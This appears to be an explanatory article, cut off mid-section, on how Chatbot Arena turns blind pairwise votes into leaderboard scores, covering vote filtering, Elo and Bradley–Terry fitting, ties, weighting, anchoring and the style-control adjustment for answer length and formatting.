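# Chatbot Arena scores and style control: how blind votes are turned into ratings, and what the 2025 change of default did to them

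## What Chatbot Arena is and how a blind vote is cast

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. Arena's staff use these votes to calculate a score for every model and publish the scores on leaderboards, the oldest of which covers text chat. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and has changed its name twice since. Since May 2025, scores on the text leaderboard have by default included "style control", an adjustment for the length and formatting of the answers.

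### From research project to company

The project began at LMSYS, a research collective around the University of California, Berkeley. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) announced it in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May 2023, about a week after opening the site, and ranked nine models from 4,700 votes. LMSYS's own model, Vicuna-13b, came first. They relied on human comparison because much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer, which makes it very hard to write a program that marks the replies. The following year, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set out the method in full in a paper also titled *Chatbot Arena*. They added that the questions in fixed test sets never change, so they can end up in training data, and a good result may then only mean that the model has seen them before. Questions that users make up on the spot are much less likely to have this problem.

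In September 2024 the platform left LMSYS for its own address, lmarena.ai, to gain more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). The founders announced a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., in April 2025, and SiliconANGLE reported it the same day in *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). When the site relaunched as LMArena on 27 May 2025, the company had $100 million in seed funding. By then it ranked image generators and other systems as well as language models, and on 28 January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena. In June 2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes.

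Chiang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that leading developers widely cited the leaderboard, and Constantin (2026) says in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses it. Part of its appeal is that it ranks open and proprietary models side by side, relies on outsiders to judge them, and gives each model a single number that fits in a headline.

Arena is also a business that sells evaluations to other firms and to model developers, including some it ranks. By June 2026 these sales were running at $100 million a year. When it announced the company, LMArena promised that the leaderboard would never favour or disfavour any provider. Outsiders can partly check this because Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes. They can test the arithmetic but probably can't rebuild the current leaderboard, because most of its votes stay private.

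### One battle from start to finish

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question of her own, such as why bread goes stale. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side, without names, in a comparison that Arena calls a battle. She can vote for the left answer or the right one, call it a tie, or mark both as bad. If she can't decide, she can write again, and the same two models keep answering until she votes, according to Arena's November 2026 help page, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. The site then reveals both names. If she continues the chat, it draws two new models.

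Voters compare two answers instead of giving each a mark out of ten. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because it is difficult to get a large crowd to mark answers by the same standard. Two people who would give the same answer a seven and a nine can still each say which of two answers they like better. A single vote carries very little information, since it doesn't record how much better the voter thought the winner was or what they liked about it. A statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, has to combine a great many votes to produce scores.

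Because the names are hidden, voters can't favour a company they admire out of loyalty, and anyone who wants to push a particular model up the ranking must first work out which answer it wrote. The crude way is to ask, "What is your name?" A regular user may recognise a model without asking, from its style, such as a favourite opening phrase or frequent headings and emoji. Arena can search conversations for the question, but it probably can't filter out silent recognition, because that leaves no trace in the text.

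Blinding also does not hide how an answer looks. A voter who does not know which model wrote an answer can still see that it is long and neatly laid out in bullet points, and may prefer it for that reason. Style control addresses this effect.

### Which votes count

According to its *FAQ*, Arena counts a vote only if the user cast it while the models' names were hidden. It therefore excludes votes from its "side by side" mode, where users choose both models. Ordinary chats with one chosen model produced no votes until 2026, when Arena began turning some of them into blind battles.

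Arena then discards some of the remaining votes. It tightened two of its filters on 14 July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The first applies to the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. It keeps a limited number of conversations for each of these prompts and discards the rest, which removes around 10% of all submitted votes. Without this limit, a model with a polished reply to "hello" or a popular riddle could win votes on it repeatedly.

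The identity filter uses a language model to label conversations in which the user tries to extract a chatbot's name or other details about it. Fewer than 4% of votes get this label. Arena drops the labeled conversations and any associated with them, so the share it removes may be a little higher.

Since 17 September 2025 Arena has also removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, meaning people who seem to click without regard to the answers. It has not said what share of votes this filter removes, and the changelog does not describe the test. Chiang and colleagues had tried an earlier test of this kind, which compared each of a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models, added up how unusual the votes were, and flagged the user if the total passed a threshold. They ran it on 25 normal users and 25 they had picked out by hand as anomalous, such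 as people who typed "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one normal user. It is not known whether the current filter does better.

In January 2026 Arena rebuilt its data pipeline to apply the filters more consistently to all votes. It reported minimal changes in the rankings, with larger swings possible for models and leaderboards with few votes. This is mildly reassuring about the big text leaderboard, since its order seems not to depend on the details of the filtering.

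### Who votes, and on what

Voting is optional and open to anyone. Chiang and colleagues listed as a limitation that they expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. Arena now describes its voters as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Both descriptions are impressions, not survey results. With 10 million monthly users, the group must be broader than it was in January 2024, when about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, but it is still self-selected. The June 2026 totals come to roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of the conversations without a vote didn't offer one, and in the others people read the answers and moved on.

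The prompts are better documented. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a release of 140,000 text conversations in July 2025, gives the following breakdown for the site as relaunched that May. The breakdown includes only the first vote of each session, so that one long conversation isn't counted many times.

| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.33% |
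| Coding | 25.78% |
| Instruction following | 21.01% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 17.76% |
| Long queries | 13.46% |
| Creative writing | 11.65% |
| Mathematics | 6.94% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one prompt can belong to several categories. A language model assigns several of the labels, but not very accurately. LMArena tested its classifier on a small set of prompts with reference labels from four larger models. The classifier identified only about 60% of the hard prompts, and about a fifth of the prompts it labeled hard were not. If those error rates held for the whole release, the true share of hard prompts would be closer to half than a third. The shares can also change even if the users don't. The share of instruction-following prompts fell sharply in 2025, largely because LMArena had switched to a stricter classifier.

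Slightly more than half of the prompts in the same data were in English, and the rest were in over 100 languages. English had accounted for 77% in the data up to January 2024, about eighteen months earlier. This change matters when comparing scores from the two periods.

Newer figures are sparse. In November 2025 Arena introduced a category for expert-level prompts, chosen for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require, and only 5.5% of prompts qualified. Battles from direct chats, which have counted since May 2026, lean towards coding and towards longer and harder requests. The text leaderboard therefore mostly reflects how models handle the requests people bring to a free chat site, which are a different mix from the work a company would need a model to do on, say, insurance claims.

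### How Arena draws and lists models

Models do not all have the same chance of appearing in a battle. When the site opened in spring 2023, the organisers paired models they expected to be close in strength, then switched to choosing pairs uniformly at random. By 2024 Chiang and colleagues had designed a rule that favoured the pairs whose votes would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In their simulation, the rule cut the number of votes needed for accurate estimates of head-to-head win rates from 6,800 to 4,400, but cut the number needed for the scores only from 17,200 to 16,400. In April 2025 LMArena said it showed the best and newest models more often, partly because users wanted them and partly so that new models would get a stable score quickly.

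Arena's current rules are in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated on 30 April 2026. Every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and in at least 20% of battles both are public. The others can involve unreleased models, which developers test on the site under code names. Public models typically have equal chances of being selected, except that new and leading ones are selected more often. To compensate, the rating calculation gives less weight to each battle in a frequent match-up. Arena states that this keeps the scores unbiased however it sets the odds. That is reasonable as far as the frequency of match-ups is concerned, because selecting a model more often makes its score more precise without raising it. But if a model collects most of its votes in an unusual week, reweighting can't correct for a change in who is voting or what they ask.

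To appear on the leaderboard, a model must be publicly available through downloadable weights, a paid API or a consumer service, or its developer must publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score. It also needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, for its rating to settle. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't pause or stop, and it publishes the score whatever the result. If the votes date from before the model's release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough new ones, because prompts and votes may shift after a launch.

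Arena no longer bases all its scores and rankings on votes alone. Since 30 July 2026 it has offered AutoEval scores, which give a new model a provisional rating while human votes accumulate. Some newer leaderboards, such as the one for agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks), also use behavioural signals like file downloads and retries.

### Preference and correctness

A vote in a battle records which of two answers the voter liked better for that question. The preferred answer is often the correct one, since people dislike answers they can see are wrong. But people tend to ask about things they don't already know, so they may not notice that an answer is wrong and may vote for it.

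Chiang and colleagues compared ordinary users' votes with experts' judgments in the early data. They took 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, and each of two weaker ones, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students judged the same answers, also without seeing the models' names, and checked the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle. The voters agreed with these experts between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time, depending on the expert and the match-up. The experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time in one match-up and 79.4% in the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute the voters' lower agreement mostly to ordinary users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

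The authors took this as evidence that the votes were of decent quality. The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the match-ups were lopsided. Both the crowd and the experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo in roughly 76 to 89% of battles. Leaving ties aside, two people who chose at random but favoured it at those rates would agree about 67 to 75% of the time. In the worst of the four comparisons, the crowd did no better than that. The overall win rates are more encouraging, since the crowd picked the same winner as the experts in both match-ups, though by a smaller margin (81.2% against 86.9 and 89.4% in the contest with Llama). The models date from 2023. Current leaders are closer to one another and their mistakes are harder to spot, so 72 to 83% shouldn't be quoted as the reliability of a vote today.

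In July 2026 Arena returned to the question and compared models' preference scores with a measure of how factual their answers were. It found a weak positive correlation and called the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning that one is a poor predictor of the other. Part of this mismatch is less concerning, because a model that declines to answer makes no false claims but still loses the vote. Users can now choose a ranking that combines preference with the correctness of claims. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* lists this setting among the optional corrections, and the default text leaderboard does not include it.

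## How votes are turned into scores

The simplest score for a model would be the share of its battles that it wins, but this would be unfair because models don't face the same opponents equally often. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) counts 129 models and 3,455 pairings with at least one battle in Arena data from September 2024. There are 8,256 possible pairings, so most had no battles.

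Three invented models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, show the problem:

| Pairing | Battles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and Birch | 100 | Ash wins 60, Birch wins 40 |
| Birch and Cedar | 200 | Birch wins 150, Cedar wins 50 |
| Ash and Cedar | 0 | none |

Birch has won 190 of its 300 battles, or 63%. Ash has won 60%, and Cedar 25%. A ranking by win rate would put Birch first, although Ash beat it 60 to 40. Birch has the higher win rate because it fought 200 of its battles against Cedar, a weak opponent that Ash never faced. A useful score has to take the strength of opponents into account.

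### Elo: one vote at a time

Arena's first method was the Elo system from chess, which Zheng and colleagues adopted at the launch. Every player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If A and B stand for the ratings of two models, the expected result for the first model is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

Equal ratings give an expected result of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. After each vote, the first model's rating changes according to the rule

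new A = A + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. A surprising win therefore earns many points and an expected one earns few. The constant K sets the size of the steps.

The final ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose two models, A and B, start at 1,000, K is 32, and each model wins once. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. A is now the slight favourite, so it loses 17.5 points when B wins the second battle. A ends at 998.5 and B at 1,001.5. If the votes arrive in the opposite order, A finishes ahead.

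Giving recent games more weight is useful in chess because players improve and decline. An AI model's ability doesn't change in this way while its weights stay the same. In *Elo Uncovered* (2023), Boubdir, Kim and colleagues simulated 1,000 battles between two models and shuffled the order of the results. When the better model had a 60% chance of winning each battle, its lead was stable. When its chance was close to 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and a larger K made this worse. The ratings settled only when averaged over at least 100 different orders. This is a problem for a leaderboard, because people most want it to decide close contests.

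The Arena team had the same problem choosing K, which had to be small enough to keep the ratings steady but large enough for new models to climb quickly. It ended up shuffling the votes and combining the results of 1,000 different orders. In December 2023 LMSYS announced that it was replacing online Elo with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses all the votes at once. It said it did not need a method designed for chess because it had the complete history of every battle in one place and most of its models did not change. The two methods gave very similar average scores and almost identical rankings, so the main gain was more stable ratings and more accurate confidence intervals.

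The new method required LMSYS to be stricter about what counted as one model. It had been pooling votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March and June 2023. When LMSYS separated them, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. LMSYS could not tell at first whether voters preferred the older version, because the users might have changed and the March version had never been compared with the newest models. LMSYS put the March version back on the site, where it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes.

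### Bradley–Terry: all votes at once

The Bradley–Terry model gives every competitor one fixed strength. If a and b are the strengths of two AI models, the chance that the first beats the second is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

This formula gives the same S-shaped curve as Elo, written with a different base. Elo adjusts two ratings after each vote, whereas here a computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the whole record of votes most probable. It does this by minimising a sum with one term per vote, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual outcome. The order of the votes doesn't affect the resulting strengths, because a sum is the same in any order.

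This is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle is a row in a table, and each model has a column. The row contains +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The outcome is 1 if the left model won and 0 if the right one did. The regression's coefficients are the models' strengths.

Further columns can hold other facts about a battle, and style control is added this way. Since May 2026, Arena has used two more columns to correct for biases it found in battles that begin inside a direct chat. In those battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model that answered earlier in the conversation.

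*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes a trade-off between the two methods. An online score adapts when voters or prompts change but never converges. A fit to all the votes converges on the true strengths, if fixed true strengths exist.

The strengths of Ash, Birch and Cedar can easily be calculated by hand. Ash beat Birch at odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, so their strengths differ by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Birch beat Cedar at odds of 3, a difference of about 1.10. Adding the two differences correctly ranks Ash first, about 1.50 ahead of Cedar. This corresponds to odds of 4.5, so Ash should win about 82% of battles against Cedar, even though the two have never met.

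These differences are converted into points by multiplying them by about 174, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Ash leads Birch by 70 points, and Birch leads Cedar by 191. If Cedar's score is set at 1,000, Birch gets 1,191 and Ash 1,261.

Real votes are rarely so tidy. Suppose Ash and Cedar now meet 100 times and Ash wins 70 battles instead of the predicted 82. No three strengths can reproduce all three results, so the fit has to compromise:

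| Pairing | Observed win rate of the first model | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and Birch | 60% | 54.4% |
| Birch and Cedar | 75% | 72.2% |
| Ash and Cedar | 70% | 75.6% |

Ash's lead over Birch falls from 70 points to 31 without any new votes between them. The gap between two models on the real leaderboard also depends partly on how both did against other models.

### What a gap in points means

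Arena scores are often loosely called Elo ratings because they use the same scale as chess ratings. On that scale, the gap between two models' scores translates into a win rate as follows.

| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher model | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 1.03 to 1 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 1.15 to 1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |

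For close models, a seven-point lead means about one extra win in 100 battles. Voters would hardly notice a lead of 5 or 10 points, even if it were known exactly.

The "win rate" in this table counts each tie as half a win. If a fifth of the battles between two models end in ties, a 100-point lead means the higher-rated model wins 54%, loses 26% and ties 20%.

Recalculated scores depend on whether the regression uses powers of 10 or powers of e. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe multiplying the coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000. This gives the chess scale only if the regression uses powers of 10, as does the function from Arena's notebook that the blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reprints. The formula above uses powers of e, so multiplying its strengths by 400 would stretch the scale, and a 100-point lead would mean a win rate of only 56%.

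### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for ties, which made up 20.4% of the battles that Ameli and colleagues studied. LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. The code does this by entering every win or loss twice, and every tie once as a win and once as a loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). Arena's older ranking code also treated a vote of "both are bad" as a tie.

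Ties bring two models' scores closer together. In the two-pairing example, if Ash and Birch had also tied 50 times on top of their 100 decisive battles, Ash's lead would shrink from 70 points to 47. This makes sense if a tie means the two models are about equally good.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, doubt that it does. They studied three Arena datasets covering text, search and images, in which 30 to 40% of battles were draws. In a sample of 3,000 text prompts, draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered, and draws were a little rarer only in the tenth of match-ups with the widest gap.

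Tang and colleagues also tried leaving the ratings unchanged after a draw, which slightly improved predictions of later battles. For a Bradley–Terry model, the average relative gain was 1.1%, and accuracy on search battles rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. They updated their ratings after every vote, so the result may not carry over exactly to a fit on all votes at once. Still, a tie on "What is the capital of France?" probably reflects how easy the question is more than how evenly matched the models are.

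Voters have become harder to please, which complicates the use of "both are bad" votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so voters' preferences between the models had not changed.

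If "both are bad" votes count as ties, the measured gap between two unchanged models shrinks as those votes become more common. Chen and colleagues found that their share rose from 15.5% to 23.3% in fourteen pairs of models that met often in both years. The effect is small. If the better model wins 60% of decisive votes and there are no ordinary ties, this rise would cut its lead from about 59 points to 54. Arena now also adds battles from direct chats, which should widen the gap slightly because Arena uses only the votes that pick a winner in those battles.

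### Why rare pairings get more weight

If every vote counted equally, the pairings that Arena shows most often would have the most influence on the scores. This would not matter if the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly right, because any well-connected mix of pairings would then produce the same strengths with enough votes. When the formula is only approximately right, no set of strengths can match all the results, and the mix of pairings affects which results the scores match best.

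In the three-pairing example, the pairing of Birch and Cedar has 200 votes and the other two pairings have 100 each. Giving all three pairings the same total weight raises Ash's lead over Birch from 31 points to 37.

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues proposed dividing the weight of each vote by the probability of drawing that pairing, so that the scores would estimate the result of drawing all pairings equally often. On 23 July 2025, Arena introduced what it called an improved scheme, which weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. Arena wanted to be fair to new models, which have had little time to collect votes, and to retired models, which can't collect any more.

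Giving every pairing the same total weight makes the scores noisier. If one pairing has 20 battles and another has 2,000, each of the 20 votes counts a hundred times as much as one of the 2,000. A few odd votes in a rare pairing can then shift the scores more than before. Arena reported that this widened the confidence intervals and left more models sharing a rank.

Choosing to weight all pairings equally makes a leading model's results against old, weak models count as much as its results against close rivals. This is sensible for a ranking of every model on the site, but someone who only wants to choose between the top two might prefer to give more weight to the battles between them.

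### The anchor

Votes determine only the differences between scores. Adding 500 points to every model's score would leave all the gaps and predicted win rates the same, so the example had to set one score by choice, putting Cedar at 1,000. Votes can determine the gap between two models only if a chain of battles connects them. If Ash and Birch had only ever fought each other, the votes could not place either of them above or below Cedar.

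Arena solves this by fixing the score of one model, the anchor. According to Huang and colleagues, the anchor is Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, set at 1,114 points. If Cedar were the anchor in the two-pairing example, Cedar would score 1,114, Birch 1,305 and Ash 1,375. The choice of anchor does not change the models' order or the gaps between their scores on any one date, but it does affect comparisons between dates.

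Readers can check this with Arena-Rank, the software that calculates the leaderboards. LMArena released it as an open-source Python package to replace code it no longer maintained, and reported that the new package ran more than 30 times faster. Arena-Rank separates score fitting from vote cleaning, so outsiders can apply the same calculation to any set of head-to-head results, including those from sports.

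The short example on the page for LMArena's *Arena-Rank* uses the 140,000 conversations released in July 2025 and leaves out the anchor, so its scores have a different starting point from those on the official leaderboard. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first in the example with 1,124 points. This is only ten points above Mixtral's fixed score on the official leaderboard, but that gap doesn't show that the two models are almost equal. Gemini's 45-point lead over OpenAI's o3 is meaningful because both scores come from the same example, and it corresponds to a win rate of about 56%.

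### Can one number describe a model?

Giving each model a single strength assumes that voters' preferences are never circular. If voters prefer Ash to Birch and Birch to Cedar, they must also prefer Ash to Cedar, and by a larger margin than in either other pairing. If instead Ash beat Birch, Birch beat Cedar and Cedar beat Ash, each 60% of the time over equally many battles, the fit would give all three the same score and wrongly predict a 50% win rate in every pairing.

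*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites research in which language models acting as judges had circular preferences, though human voters may behave differently. Boubdir and colleagues tested whether online Elo recovers a consistent order, and found that it sometimes ranked a stronger model below a weaker one when the stronger was set to win 51% of the time. This probably reflects chance in close contests more than circular preferences. Over 1,000 battles at 51%, the weaker model wins more battles than the stronger one about a quarter of the time.

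A more obvious difficulty is that models are better at some things than others. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, and used a stronger version of GPT-4 to judge the answers. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on recommending films. Those win rates correspond to leads of about 585 and 23 points. Thirty prompts is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

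The overall score is therefore an average over whatever people happen to ask. If half of the prompts were about Python games and half about films, GPT-4 would win 75% of battles and appear 191 points ahead. That figure would be a poor guide for both a programmer and someone looking for a film to watch.

Ameli and colleagues made the most thorough test of whether a richer statistical model would do better. They fitted 30 variants to 1,374,996 Arena battles. Some allowed for covariance, meaning that the results of some pairings could be noisier than others and that models could resemble one another. Others treated a tie as an outcome in its own right, using two classic methods:

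- In the Rao–Kupper model, a voter calls a tie when the difference between two answers falls below a threshold.
- In the Davidson model, a win, a loss and a tie have probabilities in the ratio p : q : v√(pq), where p and q are the exponentials of the two strengths and v sets how common ties are.

Both versions make ties more likely when two models are close in strength, a pattern that Tang and colleagues could barely find. Both fitted the observed ties badly when they used a single tie setting for all pairings. Ameli and colleagues then added extra parameters, called tie factors, that let the tendency to tie vary by model.

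The table shows some of their results. The error is the typical difference between the predicted and actual number of wins or ties in a pairing, with more weight on common pairings. The last column comes from a separate test, in which they fitted 90% of the data and predicted the remaining 10%. Because the test sets differ in size, the numbers can be compared within a column but not across columns.

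| Statistical model | Parameters | Outcome | Error on the data it was fitted to | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ties as half wins | 129 | Wins | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| The same with covariance | 645 | Wins | 17.4 | 27.1 |
| Rao–Kupper, one tie setting | 130 | Ties | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Rao–Kupper, 10 tie factors | 1,419 | Ties | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Rao–Kupper, 20 tie factors | 2,709 | Ties | 16.8 | 66.4 |

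Adding covariance greatly improved the fit to the data used to estimate it, but made almost no difference on new battles. Most of the apparent gain was overfitting, which means the model had fitted random quirks in that data. Ten tie factors improved predictions of new ties, but twenty were nearly as bad as a single setting. For predicting wins, Arena's simple formula did about as well as a version with five times as many parameters.

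The rankings also barely depended on the method. Ameli and colleagues compared them using Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. It was between 0.96 and 1 for every pair of variants, so any two variants put at least 98% of the pairs of models in the same order. The top positions were stable and the lower ones moved more. But with 129 models, a 2% disagreement is still about 165 pairs, probably mostly close neighbours. For models only a few points apart, the choice of statistical model can change which one ranks higher.

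## How style control changes the calculation

The richer statistical models that Ameli and colleagues tried barely changed Arena's ranking. Style control changed it much more, although it also alters only the calculation and not the votes. LMSYS introduced it on 28 August 2024 in a post titled *Does style matter?*, and one well-known model fell twelve places.

The post started from rankings that did not match what people said about using the models. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's leading model, and stood ten places above Claude 3 Opus. Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, was also sixth. LMSYS suspected that voters were rewarding length and heavy formatting as well as quality.

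LMSYS adapted style control from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model replaces the human voter, and developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier. Dubois and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of length and remove it. The corrected scores agreed better with Chatbot Arena than the uncorrected ones. Arena had no style control at that time, so its human voters were presumably less swayed by length than the automatic judge.

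### Four more columns in the regression

Style control adds four columns to the regression's table of battles, for the differences between the two answers in:

- length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words)
- number of headers
- number of bold passages
- number of list items

A program can count the last three because models write them in Markdown, which marks formatting with symbols such as asterisks and hash signs.

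The chance that the first model wins becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the answers on one feature, and each g is that feature's style coefficient. A positive coefficient for length means that the longer of two answers from equally strong models wins more often. If all four coefficients are zero, the formula is the same as the uncontrolled one.

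The computer searches for the strengths and the style coefficients at the same time. It can separate them because the same model doesn't write the longer answer in every battle. Suppose that Ash and Birch, two of the invented models from earlier, meet 2,000 times without ties, and that one answer is always twice as long as the other:

| Longer answer | Battles | Ash wins | Ash's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
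| Ash's | 1,600 | 900 | 56.25% |
| Birch's | 400 | 175 | 43.75% |
| All battles | 2,000 | 1,075 | 53.75% |

Without style control, Ash leads by 26 points. The longer answer won 56.25% of the time whichever model wrote it, so Ash leads only because it usually wrote the longer one. With style control, the two models get the same score, and the length coefficient accounts for Ash's extra wins.

If Ash had written the longer answer in all 2,000 battles, always by the same factor, we could not tell from these votes whether it won through strength or through length. The fit would have to rely on a length coefficient estimated from other pairings. This works only if length has about the same effect everywhere, because the formula has a single length coefficient for all models and prompts. It gives a longer answer the same expected advantage whether the prompt asks for an essay or for the capital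 of France.

The formula also adds the four effects together, so bold text counts the same whether or not an answer has headers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested this assumption on 137,113 battles from Compar:IA, a French government arena. They added a term for each of the ten possible pairs of five formatting features. None of the ten terms had a reliable effect, and including them didn't make the model classify battles any more accurately. Plain addition therefore seems good enough for formatting, but the test did not include length.

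### How the features are scaled

LMSYS doesn't use the raw difference in tokens. It divides the difference by the total length of the two answers:

(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

Style control divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so the same gap produces a larger value when the answers are short. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, while an answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The formula gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for the long pair and 20/60, or about 0.33, for the short pair. AlpacaEval's method starts from the raw difference, so it would treat the two pairs alike.

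LMSYS applies the same formula to headers, bold phrases and list items. If one answer has a single bold phrase and the other has none, the result is 1, the highest possible value. Fifty bold phrases against none also gives 1, while fifty against forty gives only 0.11. The formatting features therefore depend much more on whether an answer uses a kind of formatting at all than on how much of it the answer uses.

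The last step puts the four features on a common scale. LMSYS's post just calls this "normalize". *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study that followed Arena's method to rate eleven language models by blind vote, describes it more fully. The study standardises each feature over all battles by subtracting the feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values usually vary. The average should be close to zero, since neither side of the screen regularly gets the longer answer. A value of 1 then stands for a difference of one standard deviation, whether in length or in headers, so the coefficients can be compared with one another.

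A few smaller choices also affect the numbers. Huang, Wang and colleagues count each feature over every turn of a conversation, ignore Markdown symbols inside code blocks, and set a feature to zero when neither answer has any of it. They also use Arena's regularisation, a small penalty that pulls every strength and coefficient towards zero. The penalty can matter with only a few hundred votes, but it should make almost no difference with a million.

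### One battle in numbers

Suppose two equally strong models answer the same question, one in 400 tokens and the other in 200, with identical formatting. Before standardising, the length feature is 200/600, or one third. Standardising it requires the feature's standard deviation over all battles, which LMSYS's post does not give. If that is also one third, the standardised value is 1.

LMSYS's length coefficient was 0.249. Since the strengths are equal and the other features are zero, the longer answer's chance of winning is

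P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)) = 56.2%

Without the style term, the prediction would be 50%. With the style term, it depends somewhat on the assumed standard deviation, and would be 58.2% at 0.25 and 54.1% at 0.5.

Under the same assumption of one third, other differences in length give these predictions:

| Longer answer compared with the shorter | Length feature before standardising | Predicted win rate of the longer answer |
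|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times as long (520 and 500 tokens) | 0.02 | 50.4% |
| 2 times | 0.33 | 56.2% |
| 3 times | 0.50 | 59.2% |
| 10 times | 0.82 | 64.8% |

The first doubling in length adds about six percentage points to an answer's chance of winning, and going from three times to ten times as long adds fewer than six. Because the feature can never exceed 1, length alone cannot raise that chance above 68%.

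An advantage of 0.249 equals 43 points on Arena's scale. The conversion factor is again 174, because the style coefficients are in units based on e. Huang, Wang and colleagues' formula shows these units, because it multiplies the difference in strengths by the natural logarithm of 10 but not the style term.

A model's correction depends on both the coefficients and the model's usual style. Under these assumptions, a model that usually writes twice as much as its opponents would lose roughly 43 points relative to them. A model that writes long answers on some prompts and short ones on others, but matches its opponents' length on average, would keep roughly the same score.

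### What a style-controlled score predicts

The gap between two models' style-controlled scores gives the expected win rate when their answers do not differ in length, headers, bold passages or list items. A 100-point lead still means an expected win rate of 64%, but only for answers matched in style. Predicting the outcome of a real battle requires adding the style term back.

Style control can make a large difference. In the RSI Arena study, ten AI agents each trained their own version of the same NVIDIA base model in two stages, and people compared the results with NVIDIA's own trained version. At the end of the second stage, the version trained by GPT-6 Astra and NVIDIA's version were practically equal with style control, scoring 1,061 and 1,054. Without style control, NVIDIA's version led by 1,134 to 1,041, a 93-point gap that corresponds to a 63% win rate.

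Huang, Wang and colleagues also ran a short extra round in which these two models met 65 times. NVIDIA's model won 39 battles, lost 18 and drew the rest, or 66% if a draw counts as half a win. This was close to what the uncontrolled scores predicted, but not to what the style-controlled scores predicted. The test isn't quite independent, because some of the 65 battles were used to calculate the scores, and others may have used web search, which the scores exclude. The style-controlled scores still worked as intended. They estimate how the models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting, and the answers from NVIDIA's model differed from its opponent's in these respects.

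That hypothetical contest may not fully measure the substance of the answers. LMSYS called its analysis observational and said that length could correlate with real quality.

### What changed in August 2024

LMSYS published three sets of style coefficients, one from a fit with all four features and two from fits with only some of them:

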